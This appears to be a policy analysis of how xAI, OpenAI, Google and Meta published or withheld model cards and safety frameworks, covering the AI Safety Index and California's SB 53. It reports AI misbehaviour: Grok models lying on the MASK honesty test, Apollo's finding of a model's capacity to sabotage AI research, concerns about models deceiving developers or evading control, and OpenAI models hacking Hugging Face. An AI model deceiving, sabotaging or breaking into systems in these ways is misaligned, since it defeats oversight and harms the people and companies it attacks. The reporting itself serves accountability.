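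Headlines and reports both treated the missing document as a final framework. xAI had promised less, and a lightly edited draft would have met the wording of its promise. It published nothing until 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher counts the delay as six months because she starts from the February summit. On either count, the complaints of February and May produced no quick result.

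### Complaints from competitors' staff

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*. Days earlier, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler", so reporters were already watching the company. Willison (2025) soon noted that the new model had no card.

In a post on 15 July, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* quotes more of the post. Barak wrote that there was no system card and no information about dangerous-capability tests, and that Grok gave advice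 on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with other leading developers' practice.

Barak and Marks both worked for companies that compete with xAI, and OpenAI had refused to write a system card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Barak wrote that he hadn't wanted to post because he worked for a competitor. Marks conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have issues".

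The conflict matters little for the main complaint, since anyone could check that Grok 4 had no card. It matters more for Marks's claim that xAI, unlike its rivals, did nothing to assess safety before release, because he had no way of knowing that. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that the claim was false and that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks had also asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), and Hendrycks's reply left those questions open.

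The rivals' lapses don't excuse xAI's, because they were smaller. Google's card had only been late, and OpenAI had skipped one for a weaker model. xAI had published no safety document for its strongest model, and Nolan notes that it had disclosed no safety testing for earlier Groks either. Google and OpenAI had told reporters that a document was coming, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research. xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would follow, and it didn't reply to TechCrunch.

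xAI responded within days to complaints about how Grok behaved, but not to complaints about missing safety documents. It apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts, and when Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the change.

xAI had made fewer promises than the others. It never signed the White House commitments, so only the Seoul text applied to it, and that text sets no date for a report on a model. Had it wanted to defend itself, it could have made the argument that Zach Stein-Perlman later made for Google.

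### When the card appeared

TIME wrote on 29 August, in its story on the British letter, that xAI had yet to release a safety report for Grok 4, but xAI had published one about a week earlier. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The date alone proves little, but Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, reported in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had edited the card on 21 or 22 August. An outsider could only have noticed the edit if the original was already online. The public therefore waited about 42 days after Grok 4's release for the card.

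xAI published the overdue framework at the same time. The order of events favours the critics. Barak and Marks had complained in mid-July, and on 17 July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had recommended that xAI publish its evaluations "in upcoming model cards" and strengthen its draft framework. Five weeks later xAI did both. It had no record of publishing cards, so it can't have been following a routine.

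Factors other than criticism may also explain why xAI published these documents. xAI had already missed its own deadline for the framework and would presumably have finished it eventually. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had also begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI wrote in the card that it was reporting on the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers, including in the EU". xAI gave no reason for publishing. The criticism probably influenced whether xAI published a card at all, but the EU deadline may better explain why it did so in August.

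Because xAI's card covers the versions of Grok 4 "now available," it describes the model with the safeguards it had in August, including new instructions to refuse harmful requests. The card's low rates of harmful answers don't show how the model behaved in July, when Barak complained about it. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had launched without any meaningful safeguards.

### What xAI put in the documents

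xAI's new Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) has two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK.

MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester puts a model in a situation where lying would be useful, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting. The tester counts a lie if the model has a consistent belief and its answer in the first situation contradicts it. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 passed with a score of 0.43, meaning it lied on about 430 of the 1,000 questions.

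AI Lab Watch thought the limit was close to worthless as protection against losing control of an AI system. MASK measures whether a model will mislead someone when its instructions push it to, but the greater worry is a model that pursues its own aims while appearing honest, and such a model would pass. Stein-Perlman also thought 50% was far too lenient, especially since refusing or dodging a question doesn't count as lying. Grok 2, an older model, had lied on 63% of questions and been honest on only 14%. Stein-Perlman saw no benchmark that could provide this protection and preferred other methods, such as monitoring models in use and auditing them for hidden goals.

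He was right about what MASK measures, and xAI came close to admitting the wider difficulty. It wrote in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested, and a scenario about a zoo that might have mammoths is easy to recognise as a test.

The February draft gave example limits for how much dangerous knowledge a model could show, but xAI dropped all of them in August. The table lists those examples next to Grok 4's scores in the new card.

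| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 60% to developers, 71% on the web |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 87% and 88% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 20% | 47% and 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all of these limits, some several times over. This does not prove that xAI broke a promise, because it had offered the numbers only as examples, had applied the draft only to future models, and had left unclear whether a model had to meet the limits with its safeguards on. xAI removed the safeguards for the tests in the card. But a reader of only the August documents would not know that xAI had once considered such scores too high. Average human experts get 22.1% on the virology test, and xAI acknowledged in the card that Grok 4 did far better. xAI relied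 on filters to keep the model's virology knowledge from users.

xAI also weakened its language on emergencies. In the draft, the company wrote that if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. It made the same change from "would" to "may" in the sentence about shutting a system down.

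Some claims in the documents are hard to believe. xAI wrote that its security was good enough to stop a motivated criminal group, or any other non-state attacker, from stealing its critical model information. The same day, as AI Lab Watch pointed out, the press reported that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. Leaking conversations is different from having a model stolen, but it does not suggest careful security, and xAI offered no evidence for its claim.

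The card's refusal figures raised a similar doubt. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its test set, and at most 1% even with attempts to trick it. About a week after the card was published, Stein-Perlman found that the model would still describe how to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused shortly afterwards. He guessed that xAI's test questions were unrealistically blunt. xAI's description of the test set supports his guess, because it says the queries were chosen for "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. Stein-Perlman's test was only one question, but a chemical weapons filter should have caught it.

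In the first version of the Grok 4 card, xAI named the UK AISI as the outside body that tested the model's hacking abilities. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the name, while British parliamentarians were challenging Google on the same point. xAI kept the conclusion that the model was below a human professional, but attributed it only to "third-party testing" and left the document's date unchanged. Readers of the new version could not tell whom to ask about the finding, and neither xAI nor the UK AISI explained the change. A week after Stein-Perlman first posted his critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI had not replied to it.

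### The record of later Grok models

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. It gave dishonest answers to 71.9% of the MASK questions. xAI published that figure in the model card but didn't acknowledge that it exceeded the framework's limit. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 of dangerous tasks and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

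The framework has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the argument for one may be backwards, since a model that writes and runs code on its own can do more damage if it escapes control than one that only chats. A month later, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach in The Information, a technology news site, and credited AI Lab Watch with following the companies' practices. Outsiders caught the breach because xAI had been candid enough to publish the figure that showed it.

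According to Gallagher, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (She calls this its honesty rate, but the limit applies to dishonesty.) There is no evidence that xAI tuned the model to pass. The score was worse than Grok 4's 43%, so the limit did not make the models more honest. At best, it kept them from becoming much less honest.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, reused the refusal questions from the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. xAI reused them again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April. Keeping the same questions lets a reader compare models, but they are private and consist of single requests, so outsiders can't check them and they reveal little about a user who works round a refusal over a long conversation.

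xAI wrote that its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* was primarily meant to "detail the capabilities" of the model, including its limitations, so that people could see where it was most useful. The earlier Grok 4 card had opened with a commitment to reducing risks.

xAI still published safety results. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model came out, whereas xAI had previously been 42 days late. On 17 August it issued a revision that listed the changes, including corrected results for MASK and a self-harm test. The card had therefore contained wrong figures for five days, but xAI disclosed its edits, which it had not done a year earlier when it deleted the UK AISI's name.

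xAI's undated web page xAI's *Trust & Safety* now promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models", including safety evaluations. It has no deadline. The company has also reissued its framework twice. xAI (2025) stated in the version of 30 December that it complied with California's SB 53, and xAI (2026) issued another version effective 30 June. The December revision came two days before the new year in which the law took effect, and no critic's complaint explains the date as well.

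### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Barak and Marks drew attention to one release, whereas a ranking puts pressure on companies by comparing them at regular intervals and giving reporters an easy headline. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used evidence available by 3 June and 37 indicators, which they could weight as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

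The experts read model cards as evidence, but none of the 37 indicators specifically measures whether a card came out on time. Four of the ten information-sharing indicators cover the G7 code, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and the publication of a model's instructions. Others give a company credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute as well as for withholding information.

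Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and several of its experts share that concern. Mistral, the French developer that ranked last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because customers build their own safeguards. The objection has some force for tests of a model's behaviour, but it does not explain why Mistral had no full safety framework, which it had promised at Seoul and the institute urged it to publish.

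The table shows how Meta and xAI fared in the last three editions. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scorecard.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D (1.06), fifth of seven | D, sixth of eight | D+ (1.32), fourth of nine |
| xAI | D (1.23), fourth of seven | D, fourth of eight | F (0.65), seventh of nine |

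When the July 2025 edition came out, xAI had a draft framework and no model card. By June 2026 it had a full framework, revised more than once, and cards for several models, but its score had nearly halved. The institute reported that xAI's evaluations had "gaping holes", with no data on the automation of AI research, that there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. The Grok Code Fast 1 episode supports that last criticism.

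Some of xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 has other causes. The institute had added two indicators on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use, and xAI got an F in that area. xAI also failed to answer the 2026 survey. The grades reflect changes in the index as well as in the company, so the gap is too rough a measure to show how much worse xAI had become.

### Meta's short card and its higher rank

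Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a brief model card, and critics complained that it contained little. Nolan's article on the British letter later mentioned Meta alongside Google and OpenAI. But when Barak criticized xAI in July, he listed Meta among the developers that follow the custom of publishing cards, according to Al-Sibai. Publishing even a thin card may help explain why Meta faced no campaign like those against Google and xAI.

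Bad grades brought some unwelcome coverage. After the December 2025 edition of the index, Kulp reported in Fortune that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades (*It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). Seven months later, Meta had moved up two places.

Meta had made some improvements by then. The institute credited it with explaining in more detail, in its safety framework, how it identifies risks and anticipates attackers. The institute also credited Meta with extending its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, to catastrophic risks, and noted new provisions on loss of control. Meta's framework got a C-, just below Google DeepMind's C.

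Meta got a D+ for both risk assessment and information sharing, the two areas closest to what a model card contains. The risk grade covers a company's current flagship, which by June 2026 was presumably Muse Spark, the replacement for Llama 4 since April. The grade suggests that the panel still found Meta's testing of its newest model well short of that of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C+. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a kind of agreement OpenAI had said in 2024 it would no longer enforce.

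Meta's rise from sixth to fourth overstates its improvement. It passed xAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, as both companies' scores fell. Z.ai scored 0.88 in July 2026, so Meta would have come fourth even with its 1.06 from a year earlier. Meta's score rose by about a quarter of a point, a modest improvement on a scale that runs to 4.3.

### Weaker pledges and steady scores

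The same July 2026 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Yet all four companies scored higher than they had a year earlier. Anthropic went from 2.64 to 2.66 and kept first place, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28, Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01, and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32. OpenAI's letter grade did fall between December and July, from C+ to C. The pledges count towards the safety frameworks grade, and stronger marks elsewhere can make up for marks lost there, so dropping a promise to pause did little harm to a company's overall position.

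Gallagher's article gives one explanation of why companies retreat from their promises. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's original policy, said its strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting otherwise could mean a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, strict public limits also give a company a motive to test its models less rigorously or interpret the results generously. xAI's treatment of Grok Code Fast 1 is a crude example of generous interpretation.

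### Whether anyone published for the sake of a score

Trackers have a clearer effect than rankings because they ask about a single release. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, since Google's framework promises tests when a model improves materially. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google answered the question but did not publish a document because of it, since a card for 3.1 Pro was due anyway.

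If the AI Safety Index influenced any company's publications, the most likely case is xAI's release of two documents in August 2025, which the institute had requested a month earlier. But Barak and Marks had asked for a card in the same week as the institute, and their posts were far more specific about what was missing. The index is less likely to have influenced Meta's fuller framework, because the institute itself linked the leading companies' new and updated frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI, to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. No company has said that it published anything to improve its grade.

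For the index, the institute sends each company a 34-question survey about whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release, the internal use of models, and safety teams, and prints the answers in an appendix. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed it in 2026. Taking part is one of the index's indicators, so a company earns credit for answering. The answers exist only because of the index, and they give the public details that model cards often leave out. They are the companies' own accounts, so they need checking.

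Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half now took part, after almost no interest at first. He has a stake in the claim and gave no example of a decision that changed. The number of companies answering has also stopped growing. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five took part in the December 2025 edition. Five did so again in July 2026. xAI, the furthest behind of the American companies, was not one of them.

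## Does pressure work better when a law requires the documents?

A legal duty makes it easier to say when a safety document is late, but it did not make complaints about such documents more successful in 2026. California's SB 53 gave critics a deadline and a penalty to cite. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked xAI's overdue framework, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Both times, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and there is no public sign that either complaint led to a fine. California sued OpenAI in November, but over unsafe testing and under older laws.

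### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card can serve as the report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

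These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller developers of such models must provide only a basic report on matters such as intended uses. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

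The law also defines "deploy", which the Seoul commitments did not. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition is close to what the British parliamentarians asked Google to accept. A developer could still call an open trial an evaluation, but it would have to argue that evaluation was its main reason for giving a model to millions of people.

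The law took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't cover any of the 2025 disputes. The table shows how the law's rules would have applied to them, assuming each model passed the computing threshold. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model did, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used.

| Case from 2025 | The company's defence | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
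| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days without a card | The release was experimental | Late, because the public could already use the model |
| Deep Research, about three weeks without a card | A card was due when cheaper plans got access | Late, because Pro subscribers could already use it |
| GPT-4.1, no card | It was not a frontier model | Depends on the computing power used in training, not on how OpenAI's other models perform |
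| Grok Code Fast 1, above xAI's own limit for dishonesty | The model was less capable and few people would use it as a general assistant | A breach, unless the framework contained an exception |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unnamed outside testers | Google was meeting its commitments | Google would have to describe the extent of outside testing, but not give names or dates |

SB 53 would therefore have settled most of the arguments about lateness in the critics' favour, but it does less about documents that lack detail. The law requires "summaries", and the page and a half of results that Google published for Gemini 3.1 Pro might well be enough. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so a company can still withhold its tests of everyday behaviour, such as how easily users get round a model's refusals. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of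 information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published the system card the same day. Because the card was on time, the complaint was about whether OpenAI had done what it had promised in its framework.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, its long-standing safety framework, a model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI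 wasn't certain the model was dangerous enough to count as High, but said it could not rule it out.

OpenAI responded with safeguards against people who might misuse the model, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for users who often wanted its riskier hacking skills. The dispute was about safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for these safeguards in "large-scale internal deployment", when a company's own staff use a model widely. The Midas Project said the High rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have met it.

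OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the card. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" whenever OpenAI used a High-rated cyber model internally. OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had only "recently realized" that the wording was unclear.

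This condition is sensible because a model would need to be good at hacking and able to work unsupervised for a long time to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research. But SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it published, so the condition helps OpenAI legally only if that framework contained it.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported two rebuttals on 10 February. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. He said he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. A company can adopt any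 plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Whether the model could work on its own

Even OpenAI's reading required the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

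The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on hard hacking tasks. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one set from Irregular, a security company.

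Apollo Research scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but found that it rarely acted deceptively on its own. The risk in February was therefore probably modest, although Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

OpenAI used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

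OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that internal deployment would require. If the Midas Project's reading of the disputed sentence is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

The case for a second possible violation is weaker. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, and Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, points to the card's introduction, where OpenAI says it is "activating the associated safeguards". A reader could take that to mean all of them. But OpenAI explained the gap later in the same document, which would help it argue that it made the statement in good faith.

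Going by OpenAI's own description of the text, the Midas Project had a good case. The group did not prompt OpenAI's clarification, which came out on release day, five days before Nolan's report. OpenAI also promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework, but it is unclear whether it has. SB 53 lets a company make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place.

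The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI transparency laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it means the public may not learn what happened to a complaint under SB 53, whereas campaigners who write an open letter can at least report whether the company replied.

### Two frameworks at one company

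In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model on four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own precautions.

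On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. OpenAI had not published tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards contained ratings under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. But that framework has no category for loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's own agents had recently made urgent.

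OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. This defence is reasonable for cyberattack, where both frameworks cover the same danger and readers can see the older rating. It doesn't work for loss of control, because there is no older rating.

SB 53 requires a company's transparency report to summarise the assessments it makes under its framework and their results, so OpenAI also could not defend itself by arguing that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. This makes the September complaint easier to judge than the February one, because people only have to check whether the system cards contain the assessments, not interpret an ambiguous sentence.

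If the Attorney General counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a profitable model, and a public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt it more.

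### Enforcement by the end of 2026

California's first major case against OpenAI grew out of the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation he had already announced. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, but does not mention the Midas Project's complaints.

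Bonta sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support that claim. The state asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but it also asked the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, so the older unfair competition law may give the state more power over how OpenAI works.

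Some of the allegations resemble complaints about safety documents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests and of failing to follow "its own internal policies". Critics had made much the same charge over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the state could now connect it to an attack on a real company. The office also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

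OpenAI disputes that account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, spokesperson Drew Pusateri describes an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. When the state sued, no court had ruled on its claims, and neither of the Midas Project's complaints had led to a public penalty under SB 53.

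Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 was poorly suited to the breach itself. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the events that count involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage falls outside most of that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that leaving out such hacks was a mistake.

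### Did missing reports lead to the law?

California's Legislature gave missing and inconsistent reports as one reason for SB 53. In the law's text, it found that leading developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and it concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, a month after the British parliamentarians' letter and after the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

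The Legislature named no company or model, however, and this was one of 16 findings. Others cite an expert report the governor commissioned, hearing testimony, and concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The lapses made it harder for companies to argue that voluntary reporting was enough, but the text doesn't show that any one of them changed a vote. The finding is also evidence only about California, so it can't show whether missing reports influenced the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

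Industry pressure worked against stricter rules. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies also weakened SB 53, with the loss of provisions on safety and liability. Journalists and campaigners could show that companies were breaking their promises, but the companies still had a large influence on the law that replaced those promises.

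By 2026, advocates of stricter rules relied more on incidents than on missing documents. When Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models, they cited cyber incidents at several laboratories and insiders' warnings about the pace of development. OpenAI, surprisingly, also supported a stronger law.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, the company asked California to extend the law. It wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar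 across the industry".

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the governor that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but new ones often could not. The objection has limited force while SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, because a start-up would be exempt. It would matter more if the state lowered that threshold. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives.

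OpenAI's proposals, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them, concern security during development and would address the kind of failure that had just embarrassed the company. They would not have settled either of the Midas Project's complaints, which were about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Under a new monitoring rule, OpenAI would still write the rest of that framework itself.

### Who writes the rules

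SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. This improves on the White House and Seoul commitments, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its framework before the law took effect, and a company that says it "may" notify the police can hardly violate its framework by not notifying them. OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on loose wording in its own framework. Precise wording would have either clearly obliged the company or clearly exempted it.

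Gallagher argues that developers are writing the standards they are graded against, and that those standards are largely inadequate. SB 53 does require a company's framework to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. That last item covers the period before release. But the law doesn't specify how low a threshold must be, how much outside testing is enough or which safeguards a company needs.

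The duty to explain changes partly makes up for vague promises. A company that weakens its framework must publish its reasons, which gives critics something specific to challenge. But the duty covers only material changes, and the company is the first to judge whether a change is material.

Much of the information the law requires is also kept from the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but without naming the companies. The state may learn things that no journalist could have found out, but the public may be unable to tell whether it acted on them.

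The law's protection for employees is similarly narrow. It forbids developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. This meets part of what the current and former employees asked for in their 2024 letter. But it protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect them if they go to the press.

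European regulators can fill gaps in a company's documents more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can send developers of general-purpose models binding requests for information. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask exactly when an outside body first received a model, however carefully the company worded its framework. But the answers go to the Commission, and the public may never see them.

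Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The February dispute would be a useful first test. If Bonta took it to court, a judge would have to decide whether SB 53 holds a company to the wording of its published framework or to what the company says it meant. Other developers would then learn whether ambiguous wording protects them from a fine.

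## What did lawmakers obtain when they demanded AI incident records?

Members of Congress who demanded records of AI security incidents in 2026 got written replies, but there is no public sign that they got the records. OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld the logs that House Democrats asked them to publish, and both left many of their questions unanswered. Most of what the public learned about OpenAI's incident came from a report the company published and from outside researchers it let in for six days. Australian legislators fared somewhat better because OpenAI sent a senior executive to answer their questions in person.

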